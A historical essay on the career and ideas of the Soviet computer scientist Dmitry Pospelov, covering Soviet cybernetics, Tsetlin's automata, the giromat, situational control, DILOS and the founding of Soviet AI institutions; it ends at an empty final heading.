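# Dmitry Pospelov: his career, his ideas and his part in founding Soviet artificial intelligence

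## How did a Moscow mathematician come to work on artificial intelligence?

Dmitry Aleksandrovich Pospelov (1932–2019) was a Moscow mathematician and computer scientist who devised situational control, a method for managing systems that equations describe badly, such as seaports and cities. In 1989 he became the first president of the Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence. Tarasov (2020), in the memorial article *Artificial intelligence*, calls him the father of the field in the USSR and Russia. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, describes him as the recognised intellectual leader of the Soviet AI community, but credits much of the work of building its institutions to Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who shared his surname.

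Dmitry Pospelov's circle included people in fields ranging from computing technology to psychology, according to Andrew (2003) in *Symposium honouring D.A. Pospelov*, a report on the celebration of his seventieth birthday. This mix of fields dates back to the 1960s, and it is a major reason a specialist in circuits and automata came to work on AI.

Pospelov trained at the mechanics and mathematics faculty of Moscow State University, at a time when his future subject had no politically safe name. Most early Soviet work on AI went on under the heading of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field with a 1948 book, which the Soviet authorities promptly placed in restricted library collections. Wiener thought that the same schemes of control turn up in animals, machines and economies. Official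 Marxist philosophy rejected this view because it held that "higher" forms of matter do not reduce to "lower" ones. In 1953 the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy) published an attack on cybernetics signed "Materialist", and the 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary defined it as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

Pospelov told this story in the opening essay of Pospelov and Fet (1998), *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*. He pointed out that the people attacking cybernetics accepted computers as very fast adding machines but objected to their use as models of life or thought. The armed forces needed computers, so the work carried on in closed institutes, and the first Soviet books on cybernetics all had military authors. Three scientists, Anatoly Kitov, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, wrote a defence of the subject, and party officials told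 them to gather scientific support before publishing it. This took about a year and a half of lectures. Pospelov remembered one at a Moscow University seminar in 1954, where the argument with the philosophers and biologists grew so heated that the meeting had to stop for two long breaks. The defence appeared in 1955. By 1959 the Academy of Sciences had a council on cybernetics, headed by an admiral, Aksel Berg.

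It is a participant's account, with clear heroes and villains, and Kirtchik complicates it. She argues that many enthusiasts for cybernetics shared the party philosophers' doubts about "thinking machines". Even the 1955 defence drew a fundamental distinction between human thought and the workings of a calculating machine. So Pospelov's generation could build models of thinking as long as they did not say that the machine was thinking.

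### From circuits to automata

By 1964 Pospelov was running a seminar at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute. The institute was open to new ideas and had set up a computing department in 1951, one of the first in the country. Dzegelenok, Ladygin and Polyakov (2018), in *Moscow Power Engineering Institute*, recall that Berg often lectured on cybernetics in the main hall and once played on the violin some tunes that a computer had composed. Math-Net.Ru's *Pospelov, Dmitry Aleksandrovich* dates his doctorate to 1967. This was the higher Soviet doctorate, one step above the equivalent of a PhD, and it was in technical sciences, or engineering, although he had trained as a mathematician.

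His first books reflect that double identity. *Logic Methods of Circuit Analysis and Synthesis* (1964) is about using mathematical logic to design switching circuits, which Soviet engineers had worked on since the 1940s. Two contacts wired in series pass current only if both are closed, which is logical "and". Wired in parallel, they pass current if either is closed, which is "or". If an engineer wants a lamp to light when switches A and B are both closed, or when A is closed and B is open, a circuit that follows this description literally needs four contacts. Logic shows that B makes no difference, so one contact on A is enough.

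*Games and Automata* (1965) moves on to devices with memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the latest input. The Moscow mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin had asked how much sensible behaviour such a simple device could produce.

A device has two buttons. The left one brings a penalty one time in five and the right one four times in five, but these odds are not built into the device. It has two states, one for each button, and switches state only after a penalty. In the long run it presses the left button 80% of the time, and its penalty rate is 32%, against 50% for pressing at random. If the device instead has two states for each button, so that after any press without a penalty it takes two penalties in a row to make it switch buttons, the share of left presses rises to about 94%. Adding more states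 can bring it as close as one likes to always pressing left, even though it contains no description of its surroundings.

If several such automata share an environment, and the penalty for each depends on what the others do, they are playing a game, though none of them has its rules built in. According to Kirtchik, Tsetlin and his colleagues came to believe that this kind of local coordination was better than central direction for getting many agents to a common goal. That conclusion was awkward in a planned economy, and Pospelov later helped to popularise it.

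The third book, *Probabilistic Automata* (1970), is about automata whose rules give only the odds of each next state, so the same input in the same state can lead to different results. Pospelov also continued his more strictly mathematical work, and in 1971 he and two co-authors published a paper generalising threshold functions. These functions switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a set level, as a simple artificial neuron does.

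Titles alone can mislead, but these shift from circuits whose behaviour the designer fixes completely to devices that have to cope with conditions the designer has not specified. In 1965 Pospelov also gave a paper at his institute on the principles of creating a model of a computer's environment in the computer's memory. Tsetlin's automata have no such model, and Pospelov would stay with the idea of building one.

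### Psychonics

Pospelov thought psychologists might know what a machine's inner model of the world should look like. From 1964 to 1970 he and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who had studied how railway dispatchers think on the job, ran a seminar at the Power Engineering Institute on what Pospelov called psychonics. He formed the word by analogy with bionics, a field then very much in fashion. Bionics drew on living organisms to design technical devices, and psychonics would draw on human psychology.

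Psychologists were to identify the procedures that guide purposeful behaviour in people and higher animals, and engineers would build something analogous into artificial systems. In return, psychology would get mathematical models and the methods of cybernetics. Pospelov's history lists the prominent psychologists Bluma Zeigarnik and Vladimir Zinchenko among those who came, alongside Pushkin. In a second memorial article, Tarasov traces Pospelov's scientific school to these years and calls his talks at the seminar pioneering.

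Nikolai Amosov's seminar in Kiev was working on similar questions, and both the Kiev and Moscow groups produced what Pospelov called integral models, attempts to describe purposeful behaviour as a whole instead of one skill at a time. Bionics had more or less died out in the Soviet Union by the mid-1970s. Psychonics did not last as the name of a discipline either, though one product of the seminar survived longer.

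### The maze and the giromat

Pushkin and Pospelov published *Thinking and Automata* in 1972. They aimed it at the General Problem Solver (GPS), the most famous problem-solving program of the time, which the Americans Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had presented in 1959.

The programmers give GPS a starting point, a goal, a set of permitted operations and a table that lists which operations tend to remove each kind of difference between the present state and the goal. GPS finds a difference and picks an operation for it from the table. If the operation applies, GPS carries it out and compares the new state with the goal. If it doesn't, GPS sets a subgoal of reaching a state where the operation does apply, and starts the same procedure on that.

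An exercise in logic illustrates this. The starting formula is "R and (if not P then Q)", and the goal is "(Q or P) and R". The first difference is order, since R is on the wrong side, so the program uses a rule from the table to swap the two sides of the "and". This gives "(if not P then Q) and R". The bracket now has an "if" where the goal has an "or", and a second rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". The order inside the bracket is still wrong, so the program swaps P and Q, which produces the goal, and stops.

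The table matters because it reduces the number of paths to try. If ten operations are available at each step and the solution is six steps long, there are a million paths. Narrowing the ten operations to three promising ones leaves 729. Rules of thumb that narrow the options like this are called heuristics, and by Pospelov's account, most research on modelling thought in the 1960s was a search for good ones.

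Pushkin and Pospelov called the underlying picture the maze model. At each junction the solver faces given corridors and has to choose the best, or at least a better one. Psychologists had used this picture since the start of the century, and Simon took it seriously as psychology. Gerovitch (1991), in *The Dynamics of Research Programmes in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him arguing that programs of this kind are literally theories of thinking, which can be tested by comparing the machine's steps with a person's on the same problem. Both sides of the quarrel therefore cared about the human mind.

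Pushkin and Pospelov objected that real problems rarely come as a ready-made maze. Outside logic exercises and board games, they argued, people usually start without a scheme or a list of options. In their view, the programmer had already done the hard part by supplying these before GPS began.

A standard puzzle, though not one of theirs, illustrates the point. It asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Treated as a maze of possible placements, the problem is enormous. But each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Describing the board by its colours leaves hardly anything to search, and the difficulty lies in finding that description.

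Their alternative was the giromat, a problem-solving machine. They took the word from *The Magellanic Cloud*, a 1955 novel by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem that was popular with Soviet engineers. The machine would first build its own model of its surroundings and store it in memory. From the model it would construct the maze, working out which situations could arise and which actions led from one to another, and then it would look for a path to the goal. To find the way out of an unfamiliar building, GPS would need somebody to type in the floor plan and the permitted moves, whereas a giromat would have to arrive at "room", "door" and "go through" by itself. If the problem changed, it would have to adapt the model, and with it the maze.

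It seems that nobody built a giromat. Kirtchik writes of what it "was supposed to" do and mentions no working machine. Pospelov's own history, which readily claims Soviet firsts, doesn't mention one either. Tarasov counts the theory of giromats as a forerunner of agent theory, the study of programs that act for themselves in an environment. Many such programs also keep a model of their surroundings and plan inside it, but this similarity doesn't show that the theory of giromats influenced them. Without a working giromat, there is also no demonstration that its central step was possible.

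Defenders of search can object most strongly to that central step. A giromat still has to search the maze it has drawn, so it faces the same problem of too many paths. One can also treat drawing the maze as a search, one level up, because settling which objects to name and which moves to allow means choosing among possible descriptions. Pushkin and Pospelov could have answered, correctly, that nobody gives the machine a list of possible descriptions. But they would then have needed to give a procedure for producing them, and saying that "the machine builds a model" mostly names the difficulty.

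Search also worked in chess. The Soviet program Kaissa, which Mikhail Donskoy's group developed in Moscow from the 1970s, won a world championship for chess programs by searching through moves and discarding unpromising lines early. Meanwhile the former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer by profession, was trying to write a program that would think the way a master does. He had government support and help from mathematicians, and he continued until a few years before his death in 1995, but he never produced a program that could compete.

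Members of the Soviet AI programme tended to reply that programs like Kaissa were operations research, not AI, because they did not imitate human thinking, a definition that rather suited the programme. Kirtchik cites a report by Pospelov as an example. By 1998 Pospelov was more generous, and attributed Kaissa's victory to efficient pruning and to well-chosen heuristics that its programmers had taken from the practice of human players.

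Few problems suit the maze model better than chess, though, because the rules specify every option at every move. According to Gerovitch, the older research programmes, including search, went into crisis in the 1960s when they moved from laboratory tasks to a broad range of real ones, which is where Pushkin and Pospelov said the trouble lay. Gerovitch adds that search recovered in the 1970s and had more engineering success than the rival knowledge-centred approach, which did better as science. Pushkin and Pospelov were right about the weakness in GPS, but they gave no good reason to think that search would have to be abandoned, and their own machine needed it.

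From the second half of the 1960s, Pospelov worked out a more modest version of the giromat idea, called situational control. People who knew a particular port or factory would help supply the description that the machine could not yet build for itself. Its basis was Pushkin's theory that people think by means of models.

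## What was situational control, and did it work?

An engineer can control a boiler by writing equations for its temperature and pressure, deciding what output would be best, and calculating the settings that come closest to it. Pospelov was interested in objects that could not be controlled this way, which he called large systems. His examples, which Kirtchik lists, include a seaport, a city, a transnational corporation and an ecosystem. Such a system is often one of a kind, so engineers cannot learn how it behaves by studying copies. They also cannot express its purpose as a formula to optimise. And some of its parts are people, who may ignore an instruction or find a way round it.

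Other Soviet scientists had reached a similar view. From 1961 to 1970 Mikhail Bongard, of the Academy's Institute of Biophysics, organised winter schools on automata and pattern recognition at Komarovo, a resort near Leningrad. The mathematicians, engineers, doctors and biologists in this circle came to agree that nobody could describe a large system fully enough to run it from one centre, because the system might be too complex or uncertain, or might require too much computing.

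Yet people run ports and railways, and some do it well, which is why Pospelov relied heavily on Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers. A dispatcher with a late freight train works from a mental picture of where the trains are and what can be done with them, not from an equation for the line. In 1966 Pospelov gave a paper at the International Congress of Psychology in Moscow on solving dispatching problems with a system of models.

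Pospelov and Pushkin first called the approach "model control". According to *Situational Control and Semantic Modelling in the Energy Sector* (Massel and Massel, 2014), "situational control" replaced that name after an article Pospelov published in 1971. Massel and Massel also credit Pospelov's student Yuri Klykov, who devised a language for describing situations and published a monograph on the method in 1974. Pospelov then published three books of his own, the short *Large Systems: Situational Control* (1975), *Logico-Linguistic Models in Control Systems* (1981) and *Situational Control: Theory and Practice* (1986), which is the fullest account.

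### From a description to a decision

The method depends on two hypotheses, which Kulinich (2016) takes from Pospelov in *Contingency, cognitive and semiotic approaches to decision-making in the organizations*. The first is that people can express everything they know about a system, and about how to control it, in ordinary language. The second is that any such text can be translated into a formal language. Pospelov's formal language used triples made of a thing, a relation and another thing. He distinguished 76 kinds of relation, including relations of time, space and cause, and joined the triples with words such as "and", "not" and "possibly". In one of his examples, train 126 has to move to track six while the Moscow–Vladivostok train is loading, which becomes a short string of bracketed codes in his notation.

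An invented port with three ships and two berths can illustrate the rest. Ship A is unloading at berth 1 and will finish in four hours. Berth 2 is free. Ship B, which carries timber, and ship C, which carries fruit, are waiting, and B arrived first. The program records this as triples such as "A – is at – berth 1" and "C – carries – fruit". Then it checks whether anything is outside the norm. If only one ship were waiting, it would take the free berth as usual and the program would not intervene. Here two ships are waiting for the same berth, so the program has to intervene.

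The program now looks for a class that fits the situation. The port's dispatchers have already described one as "one free berth, several ships waiting, perishable cargo among them", and have given two possible decisions for it: berth the perishable cargo first, or berth the ships in order of arrival. The program projects the outcome of each. Under the first, C unloads at once and B waits four hours for berth 1. Under the second, B unloads at once and C waits the four hours. The total delay is the same, but the program sends in C because its fruit can spoil, unlike B's timber.

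Kulinich gives the basic rule as:

Sᵢ : Qⱼ —Uₖ→ Qᵢ

Qⱼ is the current situation, with two ships waiting. Uₖ is the control action, sending C to berth 2, and Qᵢ is the new situation, with C at the berth and B still waiting. Sᵢ is the full situation, which combines the program's information about the state of the port and ways of controlling it, for example that berth 2 is deep enough for C. The rule means that in the full situation Sᵢ, action Uₖ changes Qⱼ into Qᵢ.

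The method can't do without the classes. Suppose each ship can be in one of four places, carry one of five cargoes and have one of three levels of urgency. That gives 60 descriptions per ship and 216,000 for three ships, including some impossible ones with two ships in the same berth. For twenty ships the number has 36 digits. The dispatchers might still have only a few dozen decisions to choose from. Nobody could write down the right decision for every situation, but they might manage it for every class. Kulinich's article has the condition the other way round, with fewer situations than decisions, but its remedy is to group situations that share one action, which only makes sense if there are more situations than decisions.

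Kulinich adds that the method is hard to apply to a large system if the situations don't fall into classes. Even when they do, experts must first spend a lot of time and money building the knowledge base. Massel and Massel report that Pospelov's school considered this expense justified only where nobody could formalise the system and its control in the usual way.

Another difficulty is where the knowledge comes from. *Towards a Dictionary of Situational Control* (Malyshev, 2017) quotes a hypothesis behind the method, that designers can get all the information they need by watching the people who have been running the system, badly or "not very badly", or by listening to their explanations. If dispatchers always berth ships in order of arrival out of habit, a program built from their decisions will do the same. Dispatchers may also be unable to explain what they notice. Projecting consequences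 offers some protection, because it can show that a customary decision leads to trouble, but only if the people who built the model understood the port well enough to get the consequences right.

### Words whose meaning can change

Dispatchers also change what they mean by a word as circumstances change. At a port, "urgent" might refer to fruit in an ordinary week and medical supplies during an epidemic. Pospelov thought that a machine for controlling large systems had to allow for this, and in 1969 he wrote that the only way forward was to create inside the machine "a semiotic system of its external world". Semiotics is the study of signs, including what they stand for and how people use them.

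Massel and Massel use Pospelov's notation to contrast semiotic models with formal ones. A formal model is M = ⟨T, P, A, Π⟩, where T is the set of basic elements, P the rules for combining them into expressions, A the axioms (the expressions accepted from the start) and Π the rules of meaning. In chess, for example, all four stay fixed for the whole game. A semiotic model adds to M rules for changing T, P, A and Π, so the system can take in a new kind of cargo or revise what counts as urgent while it is running. Pospelov argued in *Semiotic Models in Artificial Intelligence Problems* (1975), a paper for that year's international AI conference, that a theory of such systems should now play the part in AI that formal systems had played at the start.

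That may overstate the difference. If the rules for changing the model are fixed, the whole system is just a larger formal system, as any program that ran on a Soviet computer would have been. Pospelov could still fairly claim a practical advantage, because the designers would not have to stop the system and rewrite it every time the port changed.

He also wanted the words to have precise meanings inside the machine. Gudwin and Queiroz explain in *Towards an Introduction to Computational Semiotics* that his design represented each component of the system as an automaton and linked these automata in a network. "Berth 2 is free" was true exactly when the automaton for berth 2 was in the state "free". Gudwin and Queiroz regard this as one of his most important contributions, because in an ordinary knowledge-based system the meaning of a sentence depends on the engineer who wrote it. But somebody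 still has to update the network as the port changes. If a crane breaks and nobody records it, the machine's statement that the crane is working will be false, even though its meaning is precise.

Much of what dispatchers say is vague, such as that a ship is close or that a berth will be free soon. Pospelov developed pseudo-physical logics to handle such statements. These are sets of rules for reasoning about space, time and cause in everyday terms. For distance, Kirtchik gives a scale that runs from "very close" through "neither far nor close" and "quite far" to "very far". One rule might be that if the tug is very close to the ship and the ship is very close to the berth, the tug is close to the berth. The conclusion has to be weaker than the premises. Otherwise, given a long chain of objects, each very close to the next, the rule would imply that the first and last were very close, however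 far apart they were.

These logics are closely related to the fuzzy sets of Lotfi Zadeh, an American mathematician born in Soviet Azerbaijan, with whom Pospelov exchanged ideas. A thing either belongs to an ordinary set or doesn't, but it can belong to a fuzzy set to some degree between 0 and 1. A ship two kilometres away might count as "close" to degree 0.7, and one ten kilometres away to degree 0.1. Fuzzy sets give a vague word a numerical meaning, and a pseudo-physical logic adds rules for drawing conclusions with such words. Pospelov presented the combination to foreign readers in 1987 in the journal *Fuzzy Sets and Systems*. Designers have to set the scale again for each setting, because a distance that is close for a tanker is not close for a docker on foot.

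Pospelov eventually called the whole programme applied semiotics. Its basic unit is the sign, which joins a name, a description of the features that pick a thing out, and a representation of the thing itself. Kulinich traces this idea to the German logician Gottlob Frege. When new facts change any one of the three parts, the other two change as well. Pospelov also borrowed from literary scholars, including Vladimir Propp, whose analysis of Russian fairy tales he drew on when he wanted a language for typical characters and courses of events. A port also has typical roles and events, such as a late ship or a missing crane, but describing them is far from building a working control system.

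### An orchestra without a conductor

Situational control assumes that a person or program is in charge, but Pospelov also explored the possibility that a system could work without one. In 1984 he and Viktor Varshavsky, a former collaborator of Tsetlin, published *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a popular book about collective behaviour and decentralised control. It built on Tsetlin's automata and his argument for local coordination.

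A toy case shows how this can happen. Ten lorries come to a port every morning. Gate A can take six without a wait and gate B can take four, but the drivers don't know this and nobody assigns them a gate. One morning eight choose A and two choose B, so two drivers wait at A. If everyone who waited tries the other gate the next day and the rest stay put, the split will be six and four from then on. If the port later moves a lane so that each gate can take five, one driver will wait at A and switch to B the next day. A central office could produce the same result, but it would have to know each gate's capacity and send out new instructions whenever the capacities changed.

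The rule works because what suits each driver also suits the port. But it cannot give priority to a lorry carrying medicine. A defender of planning could say that an economy has many cases like this, and that planners exist to set priorities among them.

By contrast, the best-known proposal for computers in the Soviet economy was a nationwide automated system of economic management, put forward by Viktor Glushkov, the leader of Ukrainian cybernetics. Kirtchik calls the vision of society as a self-organising system "potentially subversive", but the Academy's own press, Nauka, published the book, and she finds that these ideas played no direct part in attempts to reform the Soviet economic system. By the late 1980s the market, another idea for coordinating people without central control, was gaining support.

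Kirtchik also says that this decentralised vision inspired situational control. Both start by giving up on a complete description of the system. But the design that Gudwin and Queiroz describe still has central control. Its control modules form a hierarchy with several levels, and a solver takes in the state of the network and issues decisions.

### What came of it

Gudwin and Queiroz write that systems of this kind worked successfully in road traffic control, cargo handling in seaports and the dispatching of technical organisations. They rely on Pospelov's school for this and give no figures, so "successfully" could mean that ships left sooner or only that the program ran. Kolesnikov describes a more specific case, a dispatch control system for the sea fishing port that a group in Kaliningrad designed and put into practice using Pospelov's ideas and methods. So the method was used, but finding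 out whether it ran a port better than the dispatchers it learned from would take something like a comparison of waiting times before and after.

Kirtchik's overall judgement is less favourable. She says the approach had some applications, "or at least real-world experiments", in organisational management, industry and medical diagnostics, but concludes that the Academy's AI programme remained far more speculative than its American counterparts and less driven by industry. That conclusion covers the whole programme, of which situational control was the leading part. Soviet researchers also had worse computers and less money, which may explain some of the difference.

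But Massel and Massel, who admire Pospelov and use his approach in their own work on energy systems, attribute the fall in interest during the 1990s partly to the difficulties developers had in modelling complex systems with this method. They also blame the economic and political upheaval and the general slump in AI. Their criticism of the method should carry weight because they support it. Such difficulties are also to be expected when the first step is to describe a whole system, such as a port, in triples.

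Interest picked up again from the mid-2000s, partly in a more modest form. Kulinich regards situation centres, where groups of experts use databases, forecasts, simulations and conference calls to deal with emergencies and strategic decisions, as a new technology of situational control. But people make the decisions in these centres, and they also do much of the recognising and classifying that Pospelov had wanted the machine to do. *Application of semiotic models to decision-making* (Kulinich, 2022) proposes using a body of texts from the internet as the knowledge base, which would reduce the dependence on interviews with experts.

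Gudwin and Queiroz call situational control a Russian version of the situation calculus, a logical language that the American computer scientist John McCarthy introduced in 1963. In the situation calculus, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when somebody performs action a in situation s, which is close to Pospelov's rule. In the calculus, though, the programmer writes axioms that state when each action is possible and what it changes, and the machine tries to prove that some sequence of actions leads to the goal. The programmer also has to state what each action leaves alone, such as that berthing ship C doesn't move ship A, and this turned out to be surprisingly hard. In situational control, the machine mainly has to recognise what kind of situation it is in and pick from a short list. McCarthy's version is much clearer about what follows from what, but Pospelov's is closer to how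 a dispatcher might work. In *Situation Calculus as Development of Semiotic Approach*, Massel and Kuzmin (2017) propose using the calculus to extend the semiotic approach, which suggests that they think the Russian method lacked something the calculus could supply.

Strict definitions are an obvious candidate. Malyshev, writing in Kyiv, finds that the theory has hardly developed since the 1986 book and that the concept of situational control is still "foggy". For example, Kulinich uses "full situation" to mean the state of the system plus knowledge of how to control it, while Massel and Massel pass on a later definition in which it means the current situation plus the goal. A program built on one definition would need different data from a program built on the other. Malyshev's own attempt to clarify the terms makes the concept too broad. He concludes that every living creature practises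 situational control all its life, which makes it hard to say what Pospelov invented.

Fridman (2022), in *Experience in the Intellectualisation of Situational Modelling Methods*, says that earlier systems lacked strict definitions of the basic concepts, and he supplies them for a program that models industrial sites and their natural surroundings. The initial situation is the list of facts that the user enters. The program extends this list to a full situation, which is a connected piece of the model that contains all of those facts. A full situation may leave choices open, such as which of two berths a ship will use. Each version with every choice settled is a sufficient situation, and a scenario is a sequence of sufficient situations for the same part of the system in a single simulation. Fridman leaves out fuzzy logic on the grounds that the most dangerous chains of failures occur at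 definite combinations of values, which vague terms could hide.

These definitions are clear enough to program, but Fridman's way of sorting situations into classes requires a manager to give each part of the system numerical criteria, with a target and a permitted deviation for each. The program divides each actual deviation by the permitted one and combines the results into a single score, which is 0 when everything is on target and 1 when every criterion is at its limit. It then classifies situations by how much each criterion contributes to the score. This is a sensible way to run a mine or a power station, but it depends on a numerical measure of how well the system is doing, and Pospelov had designed his method for systems where nobody could supply one.

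## What did he build, and was he the founder of Soviet AI?

In 1968 Dmitry Pospelov left the Power Engineering Institute for the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow, where he worked until 1998. He had just finished a doctorate on how to share a computation among several processors. His method sorts a program's operations into tiers. In (a + b) × (c + d) − e, the two additions form the first tier, since neither needs the other's result. The multiplication forms the second tier and the subtraction the third. Two processors can finish in three steps, while one would take four. According to Tarasov's memorial article in the conference volume OSTIS (2020), this work helped solve problems such as distributing programs across linked machines.

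AI became his main subject at the Computing Centre. Kirtchik lists him as the first and permanent head of its Laboratory of Large Systems, which later became the Laboratory of Problems of Artificial Intelligence. Tarasov says he first ran a sector inside a laboratory headed by Germogen Pospelov and later took charge of an AI department. Tarasov admired Dmitry and had no reason to understate his position, so he is probably right about the early years. Dmitry became a professor at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1968, and situational control had its first all-Union conference by June 1972.

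### The two Pospelovs and the Academy

Germogen Pospelov (1914–1998) was eighteen years older than Dmitry and had made his career in aviation. His doctoral thesis was on a system he had invented for landing aircraft blind, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov*. He had been a corresponding member of the Academy, its junior rank, since 1966. His membership mattered because, in Kirtchik's account, a new field, like cybernetics in the 1950s, needed vigorous lobbying at the top of the Academy before it could exist officially.

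Germogen did the lobbying. The Academy set up a scientific council on AI within its Committee on Systems Analysis, with Germogen as chair and Dmitry as his deputy. Kirtchik dates the council to 1973, while Tarasov dates it to January 1974. In December 1974 the Academy's council on cybernetics added an AI section, which the two men also led.

The first Soviet congress devoted entirely to AI was held in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 1974. Kirtchik credits the section with making it possible, but Tarasov names the council as organiser. This makes more sense, because Tarasov dates the congress to 4–6 June, six months before the section existed. The Pospelovs gave the main plenary paper together.

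The new bodies let researchers plan projects and attract money under the name "artificial intelligence". One of the first projects, "Situation", brought all the work on situational control together under Dmitry. A regular open seminar also met in Moscow.

Tbilisi then hosted the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 3–8 September 1975. It drew 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them American. A Soviet participant complained afterwards that the American papers were very specific and lacked theoretical justification, but called them "effective". The Soviet specialists thought their theoretical work was just as good, but noticed how far behind they were in funding, training and equipment.

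In April 1977 Germogen and the British researcher Donald Michie brought Soviet and Western specialists together again at Repino, near Leningrad. McCarthy and Zadeh attended. In another joint paper, the Pospelovs argued that automatic control theory was in something of a crisis and made the case for situational control. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes this as part of Germogen's life, but Dmitry had already made the same case in his 1975 book on large systems.

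The published version came out in 1979 in Michie's series *Machine Intelligence*, and Tarasov calls it the first detailed account of the method in English. He also cites a colleague, Vadim Stefanyuk, who recalled that Dmitry's international reputation dated from the Tbilisi and Repino conferences. The timing was lucky, because Soviet–American cooperation on AI slowed soon afterwards, with the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

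### DILOS

The Computing Centre also produced working software. DILOS, the Dialog Information Logical System, was a program for storing and using knowledge about a particular subject. Dmitry and his colleague Viktor Briabrin published a joint paper on it in 1976. According to Briabrin's *DILOS Reference Manual* (1976), the program found information by its properties, started other programs and supplied them with data, and controlled the steps in solving a problem. People were meant to work with DILOS, which would handle the programs and files for them.

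Each entry in its database has a name and a list of properties, which can have properties of their own. A property's value can also be a range or a calculation. The manual's entry for "city" gives a population from 0.2 to 20, an area from 10 to 1,000, and a density calculated as population divided by area. Briabrin doesn't state the units, but millions of people and square kilometres would fit. For a city of 2 million people on 400 square kilometres, the system would then calculate a density of 5,000 people per square kilometre.

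Other entries describe processes by setting out what the system should do in certain circumstances. These entries are the part of DILOS that most resembles situational control.

Users had to type commands. To list all the computers in the database, for example, they entered FIND and the name of the division. In July 1976 the team was still debugging the part that would translate ordinary language into such commands. *Natural Language Processor in Dilos System* (Senin, 1978) describes this translator. It used a vocabulary, a transition network (a chart of what may follow what in a sentence) and context, namely the purpose of the whole system and the database in use at the time. Context makes translation much easier, because "memory" could mean many things in a conversation but almost certainly means storage in a question to a database of computers.

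Briabrin's group wrote DILOS in LISP, a programming language popular in AI, for the BESM-6, the standard Soviet scientific computer. Briabrin then spent two months getting part of it to run on an American PDP-11/45 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which had both Soviet and American members. The manual has instructions for starting the program and recovering from errors, so DILOS was developed much further than the giromat. According to the manual, moving files in and out of memory took time and could use up the available space, and a remedy would have to come from later experience.

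Dmitry's share in DILOS is harder to establish. Briabrin thanks six Moscow colleagues who took part in developing it, and names Dmitry first. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum says the Computing Centre produced DILOS under Germogen's guidance, and mentions neither Dmitry nor Briabrin in connection with it. Both accounts could be true if Germogen ran the laboratory and Dmitry worked on the system.

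### From a few dozen specialists to an association

In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists who could lead an AI project. In 1986 Germogen put the number of people working in the field at 250. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first includes only people who could lead a project. For a country of that size, 250 was very few, and the United States probably had several thousand. Soviet AI also had no journals, research centres, university departments or courses of its own.

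Germogen used these figures in a 1986 report to the Academy's governing body, the Presidium, and got most of what he wanted. The AI section of the cybernetics council became a full Council on Artificial Intelligence in 1987, under the Academy's division for computing. The Presidium made AI research a high priority and recommended reopening computational linguistics departments that had closed in Moscow, Novosibirsk, Kiev and elsewhere.

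From 1980 to 1990 Dmitry sat on the computing commission of Comecon, the economic organisation of the socialist countries, where he coordinated AI research. He lectured often at the Polytechnical Museum in Moscow, and Tarasov counts eight books by him between 1981 and 1990, several with co-authors. When Soviet researchers founded an Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1989, he became its president.

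### After 1991

The Soviet Union dissolved two years later, but the association continued as the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence, with Dmitry as president. His pupil Gennady Osipov later held the post. *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modeling*, a scientific biography of Osipov by Smirnoff, Devyatkin and colleagues, credits him with a scientific school of his own. Osipov and Dmitry worked together on applied semiotics and published an introduction to it in instalments. Osipov also proposed the name "Pospelov's square" for a diagram in which Dmitry extended Frege's picture of the sign.

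According to Tarasov, applied semiotics got its name in 1995 during discussions with American researchers. The US government sponsored two workshops on the Russian work that year, in Columbus, Ohio, in June and in Monterey, California, in August. The proceedings of a 1996 workshop in Las Cruces, New Mexico, contain another paper by Dmitry Pospelov.

*Intelligent Systems*, a text for a later conference on the subject, reports that some people were delighted with Dmitry's new approach, while others called it "a mere repetition of what we have done in the West", with knowledge bases, expert systems and many-valued logic. *Intelligent Systems* sides with Dmitry, whom it calls a global thinker, but it finds few innovations in the separate parts of his approach and says American scientists sometimes had better results in them. It values the combination of all the parts in one framework, which nobody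 in the United States had attempted. That is a fair description of Dmitry's strength, but the framework still has to do something that the parts can't do separately, and the text mostly lists areas where it might, from health care to the battlefield.

Pospelov left the Computing Centre in 1998. An accident in the late 1990s put him in a wheelchair, but he chaired the programme committee of an international conference on soft computing (approximate methods such as fuzzy logic) until 2003. On 11 February 2003 the association and the Polytechnical Museum held a symposium for his seventieth birthday, and he attended the first part. Andrew, a British guest, found "a vigorous school of thought" around his ideas. Pospelov died on 30 October 2019.

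His formal honours were fairly modest. He was a doctor of technical sciences, a professor and a full member of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences. That academy is a voluntary organisation dating from 1990, separate from the Academy of Sciences, the state body that ran the Computing Centre. Tarasov and Andrew give Dmitry only the natural sciences title. Germogen became a full member of the state Academy in 1984, and he and his team had won the USSR State Prize in 1972 for a series of engineering books on automatic control.

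More has been done to commemorate him. Math-Net.Ru lists two papers by Dmitry in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making* in 2019 and 2020, one of them a survey of "hot topics" in AI that first appeared in 1996. Kaliningrad's university publishes the proceedings of a Pospelov conference on hybrid intelligent systems, which reached their sixth volume in 2022.

The association and a computing centre of the state Academy held the Pospelov Readings in Moscow on 19 and 20 December 2022, starting on what would have been Dmitry Pospelov's ninetieth birthday. The call for papers, the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence's *Поспеловские чтения-2022* (2022), asked for new work and set aside room for invited talks by leading AI researchers. Kobrinsky and Roizenzon report in *Pospelov Readings 2022* that the talks covered new trends in AI and the development of Pospelov's ideas.

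### Two founders

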